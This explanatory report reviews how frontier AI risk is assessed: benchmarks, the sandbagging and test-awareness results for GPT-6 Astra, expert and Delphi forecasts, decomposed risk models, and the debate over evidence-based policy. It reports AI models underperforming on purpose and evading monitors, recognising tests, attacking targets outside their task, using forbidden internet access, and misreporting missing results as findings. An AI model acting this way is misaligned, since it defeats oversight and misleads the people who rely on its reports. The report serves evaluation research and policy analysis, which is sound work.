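According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The research group Epoch AI tested Astra and five other models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They considered that a failure, since a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. In a pilot experiment,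 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard of work Epoch would accept from an employee, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmarks.

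The October study suggests several reasons for the gap. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often measure progress against older AI systems instead of people, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Some benchmarks are also faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one and judged three flawed. The other four provided too little information to judge.

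Models also fall short in open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's gains, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time.

Dangerous ability does not necessarily lag by the same amount. Epoch requires almost every part of a task to be right, whereas an intruder needs only one way in and can easily try again. Most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed, but the attack still succeeded. Unreliable advice is a bigger obstacle to someone growing a virus, because each failure can waste days or weeks of work. In the trial with 153 novices, gains in the lab were much smaller than written tests had suggested.

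### When scores understate danger

Testers can also miss an ability that a model has. Drawing out what a model can do, known as elicitation, takes time, good tools and many attempts. Outside testers often get little time, while a hostile group could work on a released model for months. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the next model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

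A narrow test can mislead as much as a short one. In an earlier system card, OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.6 models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in its tests. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model later broke into Hugging Face. The break-in would have surprised anyone who had read the test result as a forecast, but it does not contradict that result, because the research model did most of the damage and Hugging Face may not have been a hardened target in OpenAI's sense.

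A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform without getting caught, it evaded monitors built to detect sandbagging. These monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Astra can control that text better than earlier models and do more without writing out its reasoning. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The test shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but it isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted.

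Some observers suspect that a later model has deliberately underperformed on tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to conflicting results on biology. Some of OpenAI's scores slipped slightly, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and another outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He thinks the best explanation is that the model recognized that it was being tested and held back. That is possible, but the groups used different tests, so their results could easily have differed even if the model had not held back. Consistently lower scores on dangerous topics than on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would be better evidence of sandbagging.

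### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) describes an early case. Apollo found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that the rates were low partly because the model was aware of the test.

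The rates in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra count the cases in which a model's written reasoning showed such awareness.

| Setting | Model | Cases showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's deception tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
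| Simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

The true rates could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes.

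A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI has written in a research post that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. But it does not seem to explain Astra's better behaviour in the coding simulation, where Astra drew 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness, though the company could not remove cases where a model was aware but did not say so.

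A model that recognises a test may also behave worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. AISI put Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it is right that the setting is simulated. But in the earlier real incident, Mythos 5 wrongly reasoned that real people were simulated.

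Models can also misjudge a test's purpose. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, reported by the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the assessment, but in about 70% of samples it was completely wrong about what the test measured. A score from such a run could be too high or too low.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that measures how reliably models recognise that they are being tested and how easy each benchmark is to recognise. Testers could use it to redesign the benchmarks that models recognise most easily, or give them less weight.

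### What outsiders cannot see

Developers know much more about their systems than governments or independent researchers do, partly because some of those systems are not public. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic had a newer internal model when it released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, concerned that newer model. Anyone who studied only the released model would have missed the one that mattered most for the company's research. OpenAI also never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face breach.

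Outside testers see only what the developer gives them. Apollo compared GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.5, not the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Companies also keep incident records internal. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed agents using forbidden internet access, but the public learned of it only after the breach in July.

The most realistic evidence may come from developers, who have a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI based its coding simulation on 54,218 tasks from its own employees' work, which an outsider could not have collected. The company published some unwelcome findings, including that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but readers can't tell what is missing. Developers also have good reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of a biology test could help an attacker. Giving a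 government tester confidential access would avoid that problem. Bengio and colleagues found that most measures to manage risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements.

### What a passed test supports

A passed test shows only that the testers found no danger under the conditions they tried. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking test that had led to it, and added tempting services outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on these services in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. AISI's simulation supports that warning, since Astra attacked in 12% of runs when the rules did not address such attacks.

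Running many tests helps limit the plausible rate of a severe behaviour. None of Astra's 54,218 simulated coding tasks received the monitor's most severe flag, for behaviour that seemed to be part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the rate is probably no more than about 1 in 18,000 tasks, which would still allow about 55 cases in a million. This bound applies only to similar work, and only if the monitor would have recognised such a plan from reasoning that Astra can partly control.

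Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would often pass too. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 48.7%. If a dangerous model would pass 5% of the time, a pass lowers it to 4.8%. Testers can estimate how often a dangerous model would pass by instructing a model to misbehave or hide an ability and checking whether their methods catch it. OpenAI's sandbagging monitors did badly on that check, so when they flag nothing, that is weak evidence that a model is doing its best.

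Testing the layers of protection separately also makes a passing result more informative. In late 2026, SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without the filters that surround the model. The version with full protection refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused, so the model's own training was providing little protection. SecureBio reported this weakness, which a test of the finished product alone would have missed, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

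Realism also matters, and testers can measure it. For its coding simulation, OpenAI gave another model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger check would be to publish the expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the observed rate afterwards. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, so it already collects much of the data needed for this comparison.

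## Expert forecasts and risk models

Tests measure what an AI model can do, and the record of harm covers only past events. Neither gives the probability of a catastrophe, so estimating it requires judgement. Researchers collect judgements through surveys and forecasting exercises, or use them to fill in risk models that break a disaster into steps. The resulting estimates range from well under 1% to more than 20%, partly because the questions differ.

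### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of risk. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

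For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm as large as global democratic collapse. They did this first assuming business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With those efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

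| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

These figures are weak evidence about the risk of mass death, because $100 billion in losses is enough to count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. If a participant added up losses over five years, an average of $20 billion a year would reach the new threshold. The 12.8% figure for false information is much more plausible as a forecast of financial loss than of a million deaths.

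The figures are also means, which a minority can pull upwards. If four-fifths of a group say 5% and the rest say 85%, the mean is 21%, which nobody in the group believes. The experts did disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The 95% interval around the top figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects this variation among participants and isn't a range that probably contains the true risk.

Readers also cannot add the risks together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they all described the same few disasters in different ways, the chance could be as low as about 21%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined risk and warn against inferring it, because the outcomes probably overlap.

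The choice of participants may also have raised the numbers. Some experts nominated themselves, and participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. People who study a danger professionally may well worry about it more than others do. Earlier forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The top figure in the Delphi study is about 60 times the upper end of that range, and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the study's lower threshold and how much from its participants. The comparison between risks is more useful than the percentages because every risk went through the same procedure, though Saeri and colleagues caution that some harms may be easier to picture than others.

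### Forecasting an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, puts narrower questions to both specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

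The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar answers. In a scenario where AI let half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

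Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' own reasoning, the forecast for 2028 should then have risen fivefold. But when the institute questioned a new panel later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The change of panel may explain why the forecast did not rise. Forecasters may also give a test less weight once a model has passed it.

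The new panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before learning the outcome. According to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

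This is some evidence for trusting forecasters over specialists, but it comes from one trial and small groups. The virologists' main error was underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners. Their two figures imply that AI raises the success rate by a third, close to the ratio of 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks, while the superforecasters' figures imply a doubling. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the virologists may have done no worse than the superforecasters at predicting how much AI helps, which is the question that matters most for marginal risk.

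Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast rose only to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that an attacker faces many obstacles besides a lack of skill.

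In both surveys, the forecasters who were wrong expected AI to pass tests later than it did and to help novices more than it did. A forecast of harm depends on both judgements, so the errors may partly cancel out, but no one can check by how much.

Forecasts of AI progress go out of date even faster. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert predicted that AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, in 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028. For the end of 2026, they expected tasks of about three and a half hours. By December, agents were often finishing jobs that take a person a day or more. They may not yet do so with 80% reliability, but the 2030 forecast already looks too late. Individual forecasters also revise in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli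 Lifland, who both appear in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

### Individual estimates and the wording of questions

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, and until 2026 he led safety at the US government's main AI agency. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions that people make today, and nobody can stop them.

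Christiano (2026) gave no percentage for that three-year risk, explaining in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that any number is a subjective opinion because there is no quantitative model or reference class to consult. But he said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". One of his reasons is the pace of research. He believes AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and that AI research itself could speed up in the same way (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

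Two months earlier, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano had put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He described his estimates as a way of "communicating roughly how big I think the problem is". Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) reports two earlier figures that he gave in a single interview.

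Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, then called a similar figure "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). On another occasion, he gave 20% and said such numbers were "just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

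| Who and when | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover with many or most people dead | No deadline | 10–20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | "Doom" | Shortly after AI reaches human level | Up to about 50% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers take the fastest path | About 50% |
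| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | 10% |
| Hinton, undated | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% |

Christiano's two estimates near 50% describe different conditions, and neither is his overall view. The 10–20% he gave in 2023 had no deadline and required mass death, while his later 15% covered three years and didn't require mass death, so the later figure isn't necessarily more pessimistic. Hubinger and Christiano work with or oversee leading AI companies, so they may know things the public doesn't. Readers can't tell how much their estimates reflect such knowledge rather than general outlook.

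Small changes in a question can change the answer a lot. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question measured parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which AI could pass without being able to do most people's jobs. Researchers can also misread the answers to their own questions. In a long-running survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, one question asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario for the pace of AI progress. The institute revised its report after a critic pointed out that it had treated these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose the fastest scenario isn't giving that scenario a 25% chance of happening.

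### Breaking a disaster into steps

A risk modeller describes a scenario and splits it into steps that must all happen. They estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these estimates to get the probability of the whole scenario instead of guessing it directly.

For an AI-assisted attack to cut off a region's electricity for a week in a given year, a capable group would have to attempt it, get into the grid operator's network, reach the equipment that controls the power, disable enough of it at once, and keep engineers from restoring supply for days. If experts can say only that each of these five steps has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, multiplying the low estimates gives a total probability of 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, while multiplying the high estimates gives about 0.03, or 1 in 32. Uncertainty by a factor of five on each step becomes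 uncertainty by a factor of 3,125 in the total.

The extremes would require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction, so modellers usually have a computer pick a random value for each step, multiply the values and repeat this thousands of times. If the errors are independent, and each doubling within the range is equally plausible, the middle result is about 0.0006, and nine results in ten fall between roughly 0.0001 and 0.003, a factor of about 30. But the errors may have a common cause, which would make the real uncertainty wider than this range. For example, if AI is better at hacking than the experts think, their estimates for breaking in, reaching the controls and disabling the equipment are all too low.

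With wider ranges, the mean can be far above the median. If each step could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, again with every doubling equally plausible, the median total is 0.00001 but the mean is about 46 times higher, because a few large results dominate it. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates argues that means are misleading for this reason. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and the essay concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. The median better describes the typical case, but expected loss depends on the mean, so a government that budgeted for the median would spend too little if the pessimistic inputs were reasonable.

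The choice of steps also affects the result. If someone splits a step with a probability of 0.5 into three and carelessly gives each one 0.5, the combined probability falls to 0.125 without any new evidence. Leaving out a way the disaster could happen also makes the total too low. A published model should therefore list its scenarios and steps so that critics can find what is missing.

### Models of cyberattacks and epidemics

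*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to attackers who use AI. The researchers estimate the risk in each of several attack scenarios without AI, then estimate how AI changes the number of attacks, their success rate and the choice of targets. They use scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to represent current AI. They model each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Sampling from the network gives a range of results, and the researchers can trace which step adds most to the uncertainty.

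The weakest link is the one between a test score and an attacker's chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this relationship is too complex to calculate directly. Like analysts of nuclear power plants, the researchers therefore ask experts to estimate the value of each part of the model, in this case at different levels of AI capability. Each expert gives a best guess and an interval showing how unsure they are, assuming the model is correct. The interval therefore doesn't cover the possibility that the model has the wrong steps.

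The cyber researchers also had language models produce estimates and compared them with people's estimates. Using language models makes it easy to update the risk model when new test results appear. But a language model has no access to hidden records of attacks, and it may repeat common assumptions from its training data.

Cyberattacks are frequent enough for researchers to compare a risk model's predictions with events within a year or two, although it is hard to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Researchers cannot check predictions about epidemics this way. The best-known attempt to model them, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. The author assumes that AI raises the share of science students able to make a virus as complex as influenza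 by 10 percentage points and substantially helps attackers with planning. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, another version of the report, estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Assuming 200,000 instead would divide the expected deaths by seven. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed this version and reached similar medians with high uncertainty, but they could see the author's reasoning.

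The assumed help with making a virus is much greater than the modest gain that Hong and colleagues estimated, and the tasks in their trial did not include making a dangerous virus. The forecast of 0.6% or 1.0% is therefore conditional on a capability that nobody has demonstrated. Researchers can still use it to decide which capability to measure next.

### The case against using these numbers

On their website, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy, though they do not object to forecasting as research. They argue first from legitimacy, saying that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that relies on a probability therefore has to be able to explain where it came from.

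They then consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One way is to point to past cases, but they see no suitable reference class for extinction by AI. Another is to use a theory, as scientists can for asteroid impacts, but the unknowns about AI concern technical progress and government, which nobody can model that way. That leaves personal judgement. Risk models split a judgement into parts, but the same objection applies as long as experts have to guess the parts.

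Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Participants spent several months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' final median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too small to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer.

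They argue that forecasters' track records can't reveal skill at judging very rare events. In their example, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and a second knows it too but never gives an answer below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet showing that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another common rule. This is a strong objection to trusting anyone's choice between 1% and one in a million. It is weaker against estimates such as Christiano's 15%, because scoring would soon expose people who often give 15% to events that almost never happen.

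Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the forecasts to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring can add to the bias. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who says 1% loses almost nothing if the event doesn't happen, whereas someone who says zero gets an infinite penalty if it does. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to choose the higher figure. Combining forecasts doesn't help if most forecasters share the same bias.

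These problems matter because extinction would kill billions of people, so even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, while a risk of one in a million might not. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates and to reject restrictions on development.

The laboratory trial changed the epidemic forecasts and brought them closer together. This weakens one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, their doubt that evidence will change forecasters' beliefs much when there is so little of it. But the trial addressed only one obstacle to one kind of attack, and no comparable experiment exists for human extinction.

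### What a refusal to estimate implies

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus and previously for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people make predictions whether or not they use numbers, and that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. She cites an experiment in which 23 NATO officers attached very different probabilities to the same everyday phrases. When two people use numbers, they can at least see that they disagree.

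She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given the attack a 1% chance, raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given the attack an 80% chance, raises it only to 10.2%. Their disagreement is therefore partly about cyberattacks, which they can investigate.

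The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, gives at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original total. To be consistent with that total, the sceptic's estimate after the attack could be at most 1 in 10,000. The error supports Hickman, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only "negligible" and then "more concerned".

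Her example of a useful forecast is the Metaculus community's prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before the invasion, commentators published contradictory predictions, while the Metaculus estimate rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is a good argument for forecasting wars but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, because the forecasters had recent Russian attacks to compare with and new information every week.

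A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection, that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. The essay calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Those are also judgements about probability, and they need the same justification as the forecasts it rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, so they don't examine why forecasts might be too low. Assigning the burden of proof this way can't show that the risk is small.

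A decision about a precaution can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Its expected savings exceed its cost if the yearly risk without it is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it purely to save money is acting as if the risk were lower than that. But if the government rejects it because it restricts people's freedom, or because it doubts that the measure would halve the risk, the decision is weak evidence of how likely the government thinks the disaster is.

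## How much evidence to require before acting

Governments choose a policy on uncertain risks even when no one can estimate them, because leaving the law unchanged is also a choice. They can go wrong by acting too soon or waiting too long, a problem Bengio named the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. The debate over how much evidence governments should require began before then.

### How the scientific reports state the dilemma

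In the first version of their report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that early measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If a government waits for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden jump in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk. A year later, they added that early measures could be harmful and that governments could entrench ineffective ones. A useless rule does little harm if the legislature repeals it the next year. But companies and agencies build routines around rules, and after ten years few of them may want to start over.

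Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and unequal access to information. Developers can't always predict what a new model will do, and they keep much of what they do know to themselves. Competition and slow institutions make it harder to act even on good evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 11 to 64 over the two years a law might take to pass.

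Some governments regulate only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and these rules have already aged this way. Developers have since made large gains by letting models compute for longer when they answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, emphasises the risk of delay. It argues that policymakers need evidence for important decisions, but that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them. This account of the dilemma leaves out the cost of acting too soon. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" because researchers can build more realistic tests, study what happens inside models and track how systems behave after release.

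The panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), but his advice leaves open whether they should start with a questionnaire or a ban.

### The case for a high standard

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same month, 17 researchers published the most careful version of this argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024).

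Bommasani and colleagues start from the premise that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them. They say this understanding is "quite limited", and that a significant law passed without a clear grasp of the risk may do more harm than good. So if policymakers want a "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They define neither phrase, so a reader can't tell whether SB 1047 would count as highly committal.

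Few people dispute that understanding is limited. The argument depends mostly on the claim that ill-informed laws do harm, which they could do in several ways.

A rule set without enough evidence can miss its target. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that the European Union and the United States had set thresholds for computing power with "no solid evidence behind these numbers". Later gains from using more computing power when models answer suggest that this concern was justified.

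A rule can also protect the large companies that legislators wanted to restrain. Suppose that compliance costs every company $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for a start-up with $10 million. This objection is weaker for rules that apply only at the frontier, where developing a single model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

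Finally, legislators who spend their time on hypothetical weapons may neglect scams, discrimination and fake intimate images, which hurt people now. Lofgren complained in her letter of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". But the Californian case is poor evidence that attention to hypothetical risks displaces attention to present harms. In the same session, the legislature passed and Newsom signed a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data.

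Others drew broader conclusions from similar premises. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Transformer observed in 2024 that many who called for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the subtext was to leave such risks alone until people knew more. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, wanted more transparency and an early warning system "as soon as possible", and thought a registry of capable models might help.

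Several of them later put more emphasis on producing evidence. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* introduces a 2025 paper in *Science* by 20 scholars, led by Bommasani. They recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, tracking of harm after release and legal protection for independent researchers. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty to hold off regulation. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested around the time of his veto.

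### Why the evidence may not arrive by itself

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that policy needs evidence, but argues that too high a standard can block the rules that would produce that evidence.

Evidence is scarce partly because companies control it. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that had caused them. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid documenting dangers, since those records can be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone who sues the company.

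The events of 2026 support this part of the argument. OpenAI published its early warnings only after the breach of Hugging Face, so a government waiting for evidence of such behaviour would not have known that the evidence already existed. The UN panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence favours whatever is easy to measure. Developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group and check the result fairly easily, but subtler prejudice in the associations it makes with different people persists and is harder to detect. Policymakers who act only on solid evidence may therefore neglect harms that are hard to measure. But this bias can also exaggerate uncertain risks, since the biology tests that suggested the largest gains were written tests, which are easier to run than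 laboratory trials.

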